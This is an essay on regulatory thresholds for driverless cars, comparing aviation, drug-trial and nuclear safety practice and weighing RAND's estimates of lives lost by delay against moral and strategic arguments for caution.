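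| Year introduced | Longest diversion | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1988 | 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| 2007 | Beyond 180 minutes (here 330) | 0.01 | 1 in 910 million |

The last column is a simple estimate. If each engine shuts down λ times an hour and the diversion lasts D hours, the chance that one engine stops and the other then fails independently is about

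2λ × λD = 2λ²D

per flight hour. The shutdown rate is squared and the diversion time is not. When the FAA extended the diversion by half in 1988 and cut the permitted shutdown rate by 60 per cent, the estimated risk fell by about three quarters.

The 1985 guidance generally required 250,000 engine-hours of experience with a particular combination of aircraft and engine. At the permitted shutdown rate, about 12 shutdowns would occur in that time, enough for a reasonable estimate of the rate. Showing directly that the risk of losing both engines was low enough would have taken about 300 million flight hours without such an event, 2,400 times as much flying. The FAA needed far less data because it measured single-engine shutdowns, which are fairly common and seldom hurt anyone, and used their rate to calculate the risk of losing both engines.

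That calculation assumes the engines fail independently. In January 2008, ice in the fuel systems of a British Airways Boeing 777 restricted the flow to both engines within seconds of each other on the approach to Heathrow. The aircraft landed short of the runway, and everyone survived. A low rate of single-engine shutdowns is weak evidence that a shared cause like this is unlikely. ETOPS rules therefore include other precautions, such as restrictions on the same mechanic doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit.

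Airlines also had to gain experience at each stage. Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed about a year of 120-minute operations before it could move to 180 minutes. The FAA first approved 330 minutes in December 2011, for the Boeing 777, 26 years after the first 120-minute rules. If engine shutdowns became too frequent, the airline had to investigate, and the FAA could shorten the permitted diversion time.

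The 777 had passed an earlier stage much faster. In 1995 the FAA approved it for 180-minute ETOPS flights before it had carried a paying passenger, after Boeing had run an engine through 3,000 simulated flights on the ground and flown a test aircraft about 1,000 times. A robotaxi company that starts service in a new city within a few months makes a similar argument, that design knowledge and focused testing can replace a long local record. But the FAA could judge Boeing's evidence against a decade of ETOPS data on earlier twin-engine aircraft, while regulators of driverless cars have much less to compare a new applicant with.

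### Flying with fewer pilots

Aircraft manufacturers and airlines have been interested in flying large airliners with one pilot at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research into two options: one pilot flying during cruise while the other rests, and one pilot for the whole flight. On its project page, EASA sets the safety of today's two-pilot operations as the standard the cruise proposal must match.

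*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, June 2025) concluded that equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits, as quoted in AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). EASA decided that it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

IFALPA, the international pilots' federation, lists the main concerns as workload, fatigue, security, pilot incapacitation, and small problems that turn into errors when nobody else is there to catch them. Its members have jobs to protect, but EASA raises the same concerns in its own assessment.

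EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to allow flying with one pilot, and the evidence was insufficient. It did not find that the practice was dangerous. The main cost of the decision to airlines is employing more pilots.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed American certification with a fatal design fault. One of the planes crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

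MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, although no single failure is supposed to cause a catastrophe. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight and correct it within seconds, so it classified such an activation as "major", two levels below catastrophic, where a single sensor was acceptable.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the sensor failure. Pilots in the tests dealt with the nose-down movement but not with the alarms that the faulty sensor would set off at the same time. During development, Boeing had also allowed MCAS to operate at lower speeds and to move the tail surface about four times as far. Key FAA certification engineers later told government auditors that they had not known about that change.

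The hazard assessment failed because Boeing rated the danger of an MCAS failure too low, relying on an assumption about pilots that it had not properly tested. The rating stayed too low after MCAS became more powerful, and the checks that followed depended on it. This also illustrates Rushby's point about requirements, because the software did what its designers had specified.

The FAA then missed a chance to ground the MAX. After the crash off Indonesia, it estimated that an uncorrected fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The crash in Ethiopia came less than five months after the first, and American authorities grounded the MAX for 20 months.

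Congress changed the law in 2020, and the FAA now asks manufacturers to verify that a crew will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. Developers of driver-assistance systems make a similar assumption when they count on the owner to catch the software's mistakes. Manufacturers can test that assumption in simulators and on the road, and the tests should include all the distractions and alarms of a real failure.

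### Drug trials

Drug developers also increase exposure in stages. In the United States, Phase 1 typically tests for a safe dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in roughly 300 to 3,000 patients, usually assigned at random. Monitoring continues after approval because even the largest trials can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the zero-failure rule shows only that it probably affects fewer than about one in 1,000.

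A robotaxi fleet needs pauses as it grows, because even a small stage of a rollout can move too fast. In a London trial in 2006, doctors gave a new antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy volunteers a few minutes apart, and most of them had received it before the first showed symptoms. All six became critically ill. European regulators later advised leaving a gap between the first volunteers' doses.

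Random assignment would be useful on roads too. A ride-hailing company that uses both human drivers and driverless cars could randomly assign suitable trips to one or the other, then compare crashes on the same streets at the same hours. This would avoid most of the arguments about how to construct a human benchmark. At Waymo's reported injury rates, a few million miles with each kind of driver would be enough to show a difference.

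### The two legs of a nuclear safety argument

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for evidence that the developers of safety software worked to a high standard, called "production excellence", and for independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues consider this approach more realistic than aviation's reliance on the development process.

The nuclear approach works partly because the reliability target is less demanding. A reactor's protection system acts only when something goes wrong. Rushby gives a typical target of less than one failure per 1,000 demands, which about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure would support with 95 per cent confidence. Other layers of protection also guard against the same accident, so no single system needs to achieve a figure like 10⁻⁹. Rushby adds that if regulators accepted that good development left only a one-in-ten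 chance of imperfect software, testing would need to show only less than one failure per 100 demands, which takes about 300 tests.

Driving is harder to divide up in this way. An automated driving system (ADS) controls the car continuously, and on most trips it has to cope with other people's mistakes. Many developers add an independent monitor that can stop the car, but a monitor that catches nearly all the errors of one company's ADS might miss most of another's. Bishop and colleagues warn that some hazards are hard for a monitor to detect, and that its effectiveness can be measured only for the particular system it monitors.

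An outside laboratory could supplement Waymo's internal release review by running the same software through road closures, emergency scenes and school-bus stops that the company had not seen in advance. The laboratory could not establish a death rate, but it might find a fault that the company's reviewers had overlooked.

### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is how safe the alternative is when a regulator refuses permission. Before automatic landing, an airliner that arrived in thick fog could divert to another airport. Before ETOPS, passengers could cross an ocean in an aircraft with three or four engines. Refusing either change made travel slower and more expensive, but the alternative was already fairly safe. If a regulator refuses a robotaxi, most of its passengers will travel in a car with a human driver instead, and American drivers cause about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths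 per hour of driving at an average of 30 mph.

If a regulator applied aviation's number literally and allowed only 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour from the whole vehicle, the vehicle would have to be about 330 times as safe as human drivers. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a company would need some 90 billion miles without a death. Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars would take about 90 years to drive that far at a billion miles a year in total. The regulator would reject a car only ten times as safe as a human driver, even though such a car would prevent about ten deaths for every billion miles it drove in place of human drivers. Those preventable deaths are the main reason not to copy aviation's strictness, and the wider estimates of lives lost by waiting depend on the same comparison with human drivers.

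Aviation software has also saved lives. Rushby credits terrain-warning systems with largely eliminating crashes in which disoriented pilots flew sound aircraft into the ground, once the cause of half of all aviation deaths. But these systems warn pilots and leave them in control. That makes them closer to automatic emergency braking, which can also prevent deaths without replacing the driver, than to automated vehicles.

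Automated cars also differ from aircraft in their use of machine learning. Aviation's software process depends on written requirements that engineers can trace to lines of code. Engineers train a car's perception software on examples, and nobody can write a complete definition of what a pedestrian looks like in every light, posture and set of clothes. Bishop and colleagues say that this undermines the established ways of checking software. Engineers can still document the training process well, but following it carefully is weaker evidence that the software is correct. Process-based approval would therefore give a regulator less assurance about a robotaxi than about a conventional autopilot.

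Robotaxi companies also change their software far more often than aircraft manufacturers do, and not all of them have a long safety tradition. Rushby attributes part of aviation's success to its slow pace, with new generations of aircraft arriving 10 or 20 years apart and only a few experienced companies building them. Even at that pace, the FAA expects manufacturers to assess how any modification affects the existing safety case. Slowing every robotaxi update to aviation's pace would make new faults less likely but delay fixes for known ones.

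Aircraft also land automatically in a more controlled environment than the one robotaxis drive in. They use specially equipped runways and have trained crews, and controllers keep other traffic away. A robotaxi's operational design domain (ODD) limits the roads and weather it drives in, but it can still encounter cyclists, badly placed cones and people who ignore the signals.

### What would carry over to roads

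ETOPS offers perhaps the most useful method. It bases each step on a problem that is common enough to measure and closely connected to the disaster it might cause. Before allowing more freeway driving, a regulator could set a maximum rate of incursions per 1,000 work zones encountered, then require a lower rate before a larger expansion, as the FAA did for longer diversions. This works only if companies report how many work zones their cars encounter as well as how many they wrongly enter. ETOPS would have been impossible if airlines had reported engine shutdowns but not engine-hours, yet American robotaxi companies don't have to report their mileage to the federal government. Requiring them to do so would cost little and would not delay the deployment of safe cars.

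Automatic landing shows how to remove a human backup gradually. A company can first let the software handle a difficult task while a trained driver can see the hazard and intervene. It can then remove the driver only in conditions where the car can still finish the task or stop safely after a fault. The rule that no single failure may be catastrophic should also apply to a car's sensors, brakes, steering and computers. The rule helps less with mistakes in the driving software, because a second computer running the same program would probably make the same mistake.

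Automated vehicles should also undergo aviation's hazard assessment, with the correction that the 737 MAX made necessary. Whenever an update gives the software more authority or allows the car onto a new kind of road, someone outside the product team should reassess the worst that could happen. Minor updates could get a quicker check so that the review doesn't delay repairs.

Regulators should not adopt the one-in-a-billion figure as a limit for the whole vehicle, or approve vehicles based only on the development process. Aviation's waiting periods don't transfer directly either. An airline might need a year to learn how its engines behaved on long routes, but regulators can detect a large rise in injury crashes within weeks when a fleet drives four million miles a week. They could instead base the length of each stage on the miles driven and hazards encountered, with a minimum time for investigating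 crashes, though they would still have to wait for winter to learn how the cars handle snow.

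## The lives that waiting might cost

The best-known estimate of the deaths that strict thresholds could cause comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. Kalra had already helped show that no company could prove a low death rate before release. In many of the futures the study examined, hundreds of thousands of people would die on the roads while everyone waited for a nearly perfect car. Their argument is hard to dismiss because Kalra and Groves accept that the first automated cars would kill people and still favour releasing them.

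### The model

The core of the calculation is simple accounting. If automated vehicles drive a share a of all miles, with a death rate of r against h for human drivers, then in any year

deaths = miles × [(1 − a) × h + a × r]

Adding up the years and comparing the total with a future without automation gives the number of lives saved or lost.

In the model described in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the user supplies assumptions about how fast travel would grow without automation, how the safety of ordinary cars will change, when and how far automated vehicles will spread, how much extra travel they will cause, how safe they will be at first and later, and whether older ones can receive improvements. The model calculates what follows if these assumptions are right, but doesn't predict any of the inputs.

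Kalra and Groves modelled 500 futures with different inputs to compare three policies, which would release automated vehicles when they were 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver. The 10 per cent policy saved more lives than the stricter ones in nearly all conditions over about 15 years, and in all of them over about 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*.

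Much of that result follows from the model's assumptions. A car that is safer than a human driver on its first day, and only gets better, saves lives on every human mile it replaces, so introducing it earlier nearly always saves more lives. If an earlier start did increase deaths, the most likely reason would be extra driving, since a car that is 10 per cent safer increases deaths if people travel more than 11 per cent farther because of it. The model is more useful for estimating how many lives an earlier start would save.

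### Release in 2020 or in 2040

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the futures in detail.

| | Release in 2020 | Release in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human | Nearly perfect (about 90% safer) |
| Year the cars become nearly perfect | 2035 | 2040 |
| Years from release to 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
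| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs 520,000 lives in this example, even though the later cars are far safer at release and spread faster.

A rough reconstruction assumes that adoption rises in a straight line and that 52,000 Americans a year would die in crashes without automation, a figure chosen to fit the published totals. Under these assumptions, early release saves about 1.09 million lives and late release about 560,000. Only about 160,000 of the 530,000 lives lost by waiting are lost before 2040. The other 70 per cent are lost after the nearly perfect cars go on sale, because adoption starts from zero in 2040 and is still behind decades later. In 2060, automated vehicles drive 80 per cent of miles with early release and 53 per cent with late release.

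So most of the half-million depends on assuming that a country which releases the cars late also adopts them late. That is reasonable for cars that families buy and keep for 15 years, but less clearly so for taxis, which a company can add to a city by the thousand.

### What has happened since 2017

No company was selling a driverless car in 2020. Forecasts of the time were often much too early. Reason Foundation's *Recalibrating expectations for the true potential of automated vehicles* cites a 2015 prediction by the journalist Kevin Roose that human driving could be a crime by 2020. The engineering took longer than people expected, and there would have been nothing to release under a 10 per cent policy. Strict thresholds don't explain the wait, because no federal official had to approve an ordinary car's software and several states required little.

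Driverless cars arrived as company-owned taxis in a few cities. Waymo's cars drive four million miles a week, about 0.006 per cent of American driving. Company ownership makes one of the model's inputs more favourable than it might have been, because Waymo can update or withdraw every car it runs.

The case for early release depends most on the assumption that wide use makes the cars safer sooner. RAND argued that developers in 2017 were learning slowly because their test fleets were small, and that widespread use would give them more roads, weather and mistakes to learn from. But Waymo's researchers reported 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes after only 56.7 million driverless miles, a distance Americans drive in about nine minutes. A small fleet was enough to pass the 75 per cent threshold for injuries on city streets. Waymo's injury results have since held steady while its mileage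 has multiplied, although moves into harder areas may have hidden some improvement.

Tesla's approach is closer to what advocates of wide use recommend. It put supervised software in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, yet its taxis first ran without an employee aboard almost four years after Waymo removed the driver in San Francisco. The comparison is imperfect because the two companies use different sensors, but driving an enormous number of miles didn't guarantee faster progress.

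Engineers do learn some things from deployment that they miss in testing, as happened with airbags. General Motors first offered them in the early 1970s, and early designs injured or killed some people in crashes they would otherwise have survived, most often children and small adults sitting close to the dashboard. Engineers then changed the designs. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates of 320 deaths from airbag deployments up to the start of 2009 and 50,457 lives saved between 1975 and 2017. They also observe that step changes in a safety technology usually slow down once it is on the market, which is the opposite of what the 2020 example assumes. Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones fits both observations, since the fault came to light in public service and a few thousand cars were enough to reveal it.

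American road deaths have also fallen, from more than 37,000 in 2016 to 36,640 in 2025. If deaths without automation stayed at the 2025 level instead of averaging 52,000 a year, the reconstruction's estimate of lives lost by waiting would fall from 530,000 to about 370,000.

The number of lives lost by waiting could fall further if governments made ordinary driving safer, because automated cars would then have fewer deaths left to prevent. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, points to speed limiters, traffic cameras, smaller vehicles and redesigned streets, most of which are cheap and available now. Zipper worries that politicians will use the promise of automation as an excuse to put off such measures.

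Zipper's other objection is that cheap, comfortable automated rides will increase total driving. If all cars were automated, 20 per cent safer and driven 30 per cent more, crashes would rise by 4 per cent (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). The extra driving is a serious problem for a policy of releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer. It matters much less for cars that are 80 per cent safer, which would cut crashes by about three quarters even if driven 30 per cent more.

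### If nobody knows how safe the car is

The 10 per cent policy also depends on someone being able to tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. By the method Kalra used with Paddock, showing a 10 per cent lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles, or 51 years of driving by Waymo's planned fleet of 20,000 cars. In RAND's article, Kalra acknowledged the difficulty of knowing, before wide use, "when the cars' safety reaches a particular level".

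Early release can be justified even when a car's safety is uncertain. The mayor thought a car might be half as dangerous as human drivers or twice as dangerous. Over a year, a full fleet of 20,000 would prevent 5.5 deaths in the first case and add 11 in the second. If she goes by expected deaths alone, she should release the full fleet when she is more than two-thirds sure the car is the safer one, and begin with a small trial when she is less sure. At even odds, full release would add an average of 2.75 deaths in the first year.

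Her answer changes if she can identify and withdraw a dangerous fleet after three months. In that case, 2.75 lives would be lost to the bad cars instead of 11, and she would need to be only one-third sure that the car was the good one to favour full release. The case for releasing the cars quickly is therefore much stronger where the regulator receives mileage and crash data promptly and has the power to stop the cars. It is weaker for privately owned cars, which are harder to take off the road, and for companies that don't publish their mileage.

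Her estimate may also be biased. A company applies for approval when its own tests go well, which is sometimes due to luck, so the cars submitted will on average be somewhat less safe than their test results suggest. If a regulator set the threshold at exactly 10 per cent, some of the cars that met it would be more dangerous than human drivers.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggested that releasing automated cars before they were as safe as the average human driver might save more lives overall, if early use made them improve fast enough. Waymo's record gives little support for this approach, because its cars became much safer than the average human driver without being released that early.

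### Backlash and a family tie

Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She and Groves did not conclude that regulators should release every car that beat the average driver. Kalra warned that a backlash after a crash, even one caused by a fairly safe car, "could grind the industry to a halt" and might cause the greatest loss of life of all (RAND).

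It is easy to work out how likely a backlash would have to be to change the answer. If releasing a year earlier brings forward all later adoption by a year, but carries an added chance p of a backlash that sets adoption back ten years, the two effects cancel when

p × 10 = 1

so early release is worthwhile only if the added risk of such a backlash is below 10 per cent. The number of lives saved each year doesn't matter, because it appears on both sides.

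The one real test since 2017 was Cruise's crash in October 2023. Cruise did not survive the aftermath, but Waymo opened its San Francisco service to everyone eight months after the crash. The industry kept going partly because the state could tell the two operators apart. A worse crash might have a wider effect, and surveys of public trust suggest that this worry is reasonable. Congress has also turned against a safety device before. Slotkin's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes the 1974 rule that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seatbelts. The rule worked, but drivers hated it, and Congress outlawed it within a year.

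When Kalra did the research, her spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and he had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless-car project. RAND disclosed this and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report, which RAND funded from donations and its own income. This connection is a reason to check the assumptions carefully. Doing so is fairly easy because RAND put a version of the model online, the *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), where readers can change inputs they find too optimistic.

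### The doctors' case for speed

Since late 2025 the most prominent argument against delay has come from doctors. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, wrote in the *New York Times* that there was a "public health imperative" to expand automated vehicles quickly. In May 2026 Slotkin, the cardiologist Eric Topol and 18 other clinicians published an open letter. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths* cites more than 39,000 road deaths in 2024, 5.1 million injuries needing medical attention in 2023 and a yearly cost above $1 trillion. It contrasts these figures with Waymo's 92 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles.

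The letter asks state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage deployment "where the data supports it". It names New York, Massachusetts, Washington state, Minnesota and Washington, D.C. as places that have blocked the vehicles or are trying to. It also asks Congress and NHTSA to make every operator report its mileage and submit to independent audits. The letter seeks better safety checks as much as faster approval, and most advocates of caution could sign it.

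Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study the letter relies on. Slotkin co-founded a healthcare venture firm but says that neither he nor Topol has a financial interest in any automated-vehicle company or is paid for the advocacy. The insurers' institute found a similar reduction in injury crashes, so the evidence doesn't come only from Waymo.

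Slotkin's main analogy is a drug trial that doctors stop early because the treatment works so well that giving anyone a placebo would be wrong. Daniel Kraft, another signatory, told the healthcare newsletter Hospitalogy (2026) that he wants Congress to create a board that could stop both unsafe vehicle trials and the "human-driver placebo arm". In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) sets Slotkin's analogy beside the opposite one, from someone who has written a book on automated driving and thinks a drug trial with as many deaths would surely have been halted.

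That second argument is weak as it stands. Trial monitors compare deaths among treated patients with deaths in the control group, and people die in trials of good cancer drugs. Slotkin's version has problems too. Trials that are stopped early usually have random assignment and stopping rules fixed in advance, and Waymo's comparison has neither. The Hospitalogy article calls the benefit a "mortality reduction", but the 92 per cent figure covers serious injuries and deaths together, and Waymo hasn't driven far enough to measure deaths separately. Most importantly, stopping a trial leads to approval of one drug for the kind of patients it was tested on. The equivalent would be to speed up Waymo's deployment on city streets, which wouldn't justify doing the same for Tesla's cars or for Waymo's on freeways.

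Some claims about how many deaths automated cars could prevent are also loose. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin suggested that 30 per cent adoption might cut deaths by 40 per cent, after saying "let's make up a number". If automated cars replaced 30 per cent of ordinary driving and never killed anyone, deaths would fall by about 30 per cent. For a larger fall, they would have to replace unusually dangerous driving or prevent crashes among the remaining human drivers.

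Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and colleagues in Toronto published a more careful forecast of injuries over a decade in a *JAMA Surgery* research letter. Byford reports in *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* that more than 67,000 injuries are avoided in their lowest scenario, where automated vehicles drive 1 per cent of American miles with half the injury risk of human drivers. In the highest, the vehicles reach 10 per cent of miles by 2035 with 80 per cent less risk, and more than a million injuries are avoided. None of the scenarios moved injuries outside the range of uncertainty in the baseline forecast. Malhotra was surprised by how much the totals depended on adoption, and told Howe in *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?* that the highest scenario would take "a monumental effort".

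Even the lowest scenario, one per cent of American driving, is a long way off. It would take about 33 billion miles a year, and Waymo's 20,000 cars would drive one billion.

### A lasting delay and a temporary one

How many lives a delay costs depends mainly on whether later growth makes up for it. Let L be the number of lives that automated vehicles save each year once adoption has levelled off. If a rule moves the entire adoption curve back by d years, the country gets the same yearly savings d years later all the way along. By the time both curves are flat, the delayed one has missed d years at the full rate:

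lives lost ≈ d × L

Suppose automated vehicles end up with 80 per cent of miles and cause 80 per cent fewer deaths per mile, in line with Waymo's injury results, though nobody has yet shown such a reduction for deaths. With 36,640 deaths a year to start from,

L = 36,640 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 23,400

A one-year delay that is never made up would therefore lead to about 23,400 additional deaths. Almost all of them would occur over the decades when most people switch to automated vehicles, rather than in the year of the delay.

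A rule might instead slow only the early fleet. Waymo reportedly wants to grow from 8,000 cars at the end of 2026 to 20,000 at the end of 2027. If regulators held it at 8,000 through 2027 and it then grew to 20,000 by the end of 2028, it would drive 12,000 fewer car-years than if it had reached 20,000 on schedule and stayed there, assuming steady growth in both cases. That is 600 million miles at 50,000 miles per car each year. Human drivers would cause 6.6 deaths over that distance, and automated cars with 80 per cent fewer deaths would prevent about five of them. At Waymo's reported rates, the hold would also lead to about 120 more serious-injury crashes and 1,900 more injury crashes in all.

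| Effect of a one-year hold in 2027 | Approximate lives lost |
|---|---|
| Waymo catches up by the end of 2028 | 5 |
| Mass adoption also arrives a week later | 450 |
| Mass adoption also arrives a month later | 2,000 |
| The entire adoption curve moves back a year | 23,400 |

The two extremes differ by a factor of more than 4,000. The rows between them provide the best argument against relying on the small number alone. At 23,400 lives a year, each day of lasting delay means 64 more deaths. A hold that delayed mass adoption by only two hours would lead to as many deaths in the long run as it did directly.

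The same arithmetic can favour caution. If a year's hold let engineers find a fault that would otherwise have caused a notorious crash, and so spared the industry a month of lost progress, it would save about 2,000 lives. The answer depends on how much a hold speeds or slows later progress, which nobody can estimate to within a month. Advocates of speed who multiply today's delay by the lives saved in 2060 are guessing at this effect, as are advocates of caution who count only the taxis kept off the road.

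### Which kind real rules impose

California's permit process seems to have caused mostly temporary delays. The CPUC approved Waymo's larger territory almost nine months after the DMV did, but even then Waymo wasn't ready to open all of it. Hubbard notes that the area in Waymo's filings then grew from five counties to 18. Waymo's readiness seems to have limited its expansion at least as much as the permit did.

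The freeway pause in the spring and summer of 2026 is a small test of whether deployment can catch up after a delay. Waymo's California rides fell from about 315,000 a week in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record of about 357,000 in September as freeway access returned. The fleet kept growing during the pause, so cars were available when demand came back. It is hard to find any lasting loss of growth in these figures, although the pause was short and other things changed as well.

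A temporary restriction could cause a lasting delay if some companies can't afford to wait. Waymo has raised $5 billion for its expansion, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026), and can probably wait out a year's restriction. A smaller company might run out of cash, and even General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. If a restriction drives out a competitor that would have brought prices down, mass adoption may well come later.

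An open-ended block is different because the number of deaths it fails to prevent grows every year it lasts. In a state with 1,000 road deaths a year, keeping out 1,000 Waymo taxis would at first result in fewer than one extra death every two years. If the state still kept driverless cars out once the rest of the country had reached mass adoption, the block would result in about 640 extra deaths a year. A legislature could therefore block the cars for two or three years and do little harm, provided it used that time to write proper rules. The places named in the doctors' letter are open to criticism mainly where they have set no standard that a company could meet.

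A strict threshold can have the same effect if developers can't gather the evidence for it. Suppose every company had to pass Kalra and Paddock's test of death-free mileage before it could carry the public, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years. If that delayed the entire adoption curve, about 290,000 more people would die. RAND's argument is strongest against this sort of rule, but no American regulator requires anything like it. California's draft rules call for 50,000 test miles, which ten cars driving as much as taxis could cover in about five weeks.

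RAND's choice between 10 and 90 per cent also matters less now for Waymo, whose cars already beat the stricter figure on serious-injury crashes in cities. It still matters for companies that arrive later, but their cars will replace other driverless cars as well as human drivers. Suppose a newcomer is 10 per cent safer than human drivers, causing 9.9 deaths per billion miles instead of 11, while Waymo causes 2.2. If more than one in eight of the newcomer's miles would otherwise have been in a Waymo, its arrival increases deaths. In San Francisco, where Waymo is already common, a regulator could reasonably ask for much more than 10 per cent. In a town with no driverless service, the same requirement might keep out the only available car that is safer than local drivers.

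## Imposed risk and public trust

There are two more arguments for caution. The moral argument is that killing people is worse than failing to save them, especially if they never agreed to the risk. Estimates of the lives lost by waiting leave out this difference because they count every death alike, whoever causes it. The strategic argument is that an early disaster could delay automation so much that more people would die than if companies had been cautious. The simplest estimates leave out this possibility because they assume that the public will keep accepting the cars after a bad crash.

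### The moral argument

It has three premises:

- Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers did not agree to share the road with driverless cars.
- Causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one.
- A company that releases the cars profits from a risk that other people bear.

If these claims are true, a company can't justify releasing its cars just by showing that they would save slightly more people than they killed. It would need a wide safety margin and good evidence for it, and should keep its fleet small until it had that evidence.

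Someone who books a robotaxi consents to its risk, but the cyclist in the next lane hasn't, and many people would refuse if asked. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 51 per cent opposed allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31 per cent supported it.

But nobody asks pedestrians to approve human drivers either. A newly licensed 17-year-old puts a whole neighbourhood at some risk, and if everyone exposed had to agree, nobody could drive. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson therefore proposes instead that society may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Human driving roughly meets this condition, because most people endangered by cars also travel in them.

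Residents outside the service area bear some of the risk from robotaxis without getting the rides, so a defender of the premise could argue that robotaxis don't meet it yet. But those residents still benefit if the cars replace more dangerous human drivers. The lack of consent is a good reason to give elected officials a say and to make companies show that their cars make people outside them safer, but not to keep out cars that meet that standard.

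In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot imagined a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient who couldn't be moved. Foot thought the hospital must not make the gas, because the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. A company whose automated vehicles save some road users and kill others seems to be in the same position.

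One objection is that the room was safe until the hospital made the gas, whereas the streets are already dangerous. A passenger who can't get a robotaxi will usually travel the same streets with a human driver, who might also kill someone. That makes the fleet more like the runaway trolley in Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985). She argued that a bystander may turn the trolley away from five people and towards one because the bystander only redirects an existing threat, though she later changed her mind. The comparison works for miles that replace human driving, but not for the extra miles that robotaxis drive empty, which are a new threat.

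The company can't rely entirely on this objection. If it stays out of the city, it kills nobody, and human drivers are responsible for what they do. But the regulator licenses both human drivers and driverless cars, and people will die under either licence. The distinction between causing deaths and failing to prevent them therefore gives a company a stronger reason for restraint than it gives a regulator.

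Profit gives a company that deploys automated vehicles a motive to underestimate the risk, and it seems unfair for the company to keep the gains while the victims bear the losses. However, profit does not make a death worse for the victim, and taxi firms and carmakers also profit from activities that put other people at risk.

Strict liability would address the unfairness by making the company pay for every death its cars caused, without the family having to prove negligence. Suppose it paid $13 million per death, close to the value the US Department of Transportation uses to assess safety rules. A fleet that caused 2.2 deaths per billion miles would owe about three cents a mile, and one as deadly as human drivers would owe about 14 cents. A safe company could afford to pay, and a dangerous one would have a strong reason to improve. Money doesn't make up for a death, though, so liability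 can't replace a safety threshold.

### Ten killed and thirty saved

Suppose human drivers would kill 40 people next year in a city of a million. A driverless fleet would save 30 of them but kill 10 people who would otherwise have lived, so 20 people would die instead of 40.

Someone who thinks causing a death is w times as bad as failing to prevent one should reject the fleet if

10 × w > 30

that is, if w is more than three. The same reasoning gives a general threshold. On the most pessimistic assumption, everyone the fleet kills would otherwise have lived. If human drivers cause h deaths per mile and the fleet causes r, release is then justified only when

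r < h / w

If a death caused by an automated car is given three times the weight of a death caused by a human driver, the car must be at least three times as safe as human drivers to justify its release. A car that is 10 per cent safer fails this test if the weight is more than about 1.1, so even a slight preference for not causing deaths undermines the case for releasing it. A car five times as safe passes at any weight up to five.

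Nobody can know in advance who the ten will be. If the risk is spread evenly, the fleet cuts every resident's chance of dying from 40 in a million to 20 in a million, so at the start of the year the ten have as much reason to welcome the fleet as anyone else. Johann Frick, in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), defends judging policies by each person's prospects beforehand. This approach also explains why Foot's hospital seems worse, since the patient in the next room has no prospect of benefiting from the gas.

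The answer changes if the danger falls on one group. Suppose all ten new victims live in a district of 200,000 people that gets only its proportional share of the benefit, six of the 30 lives saved. The residents' risk rises from 40 to 60 in a million, while everyone else's falls to 10 in a million. The residents can fairly complain that the city has made others safer by putting them in more danger, and pedestrians could make the same complaint if an automated fleet shifted risk onto them.

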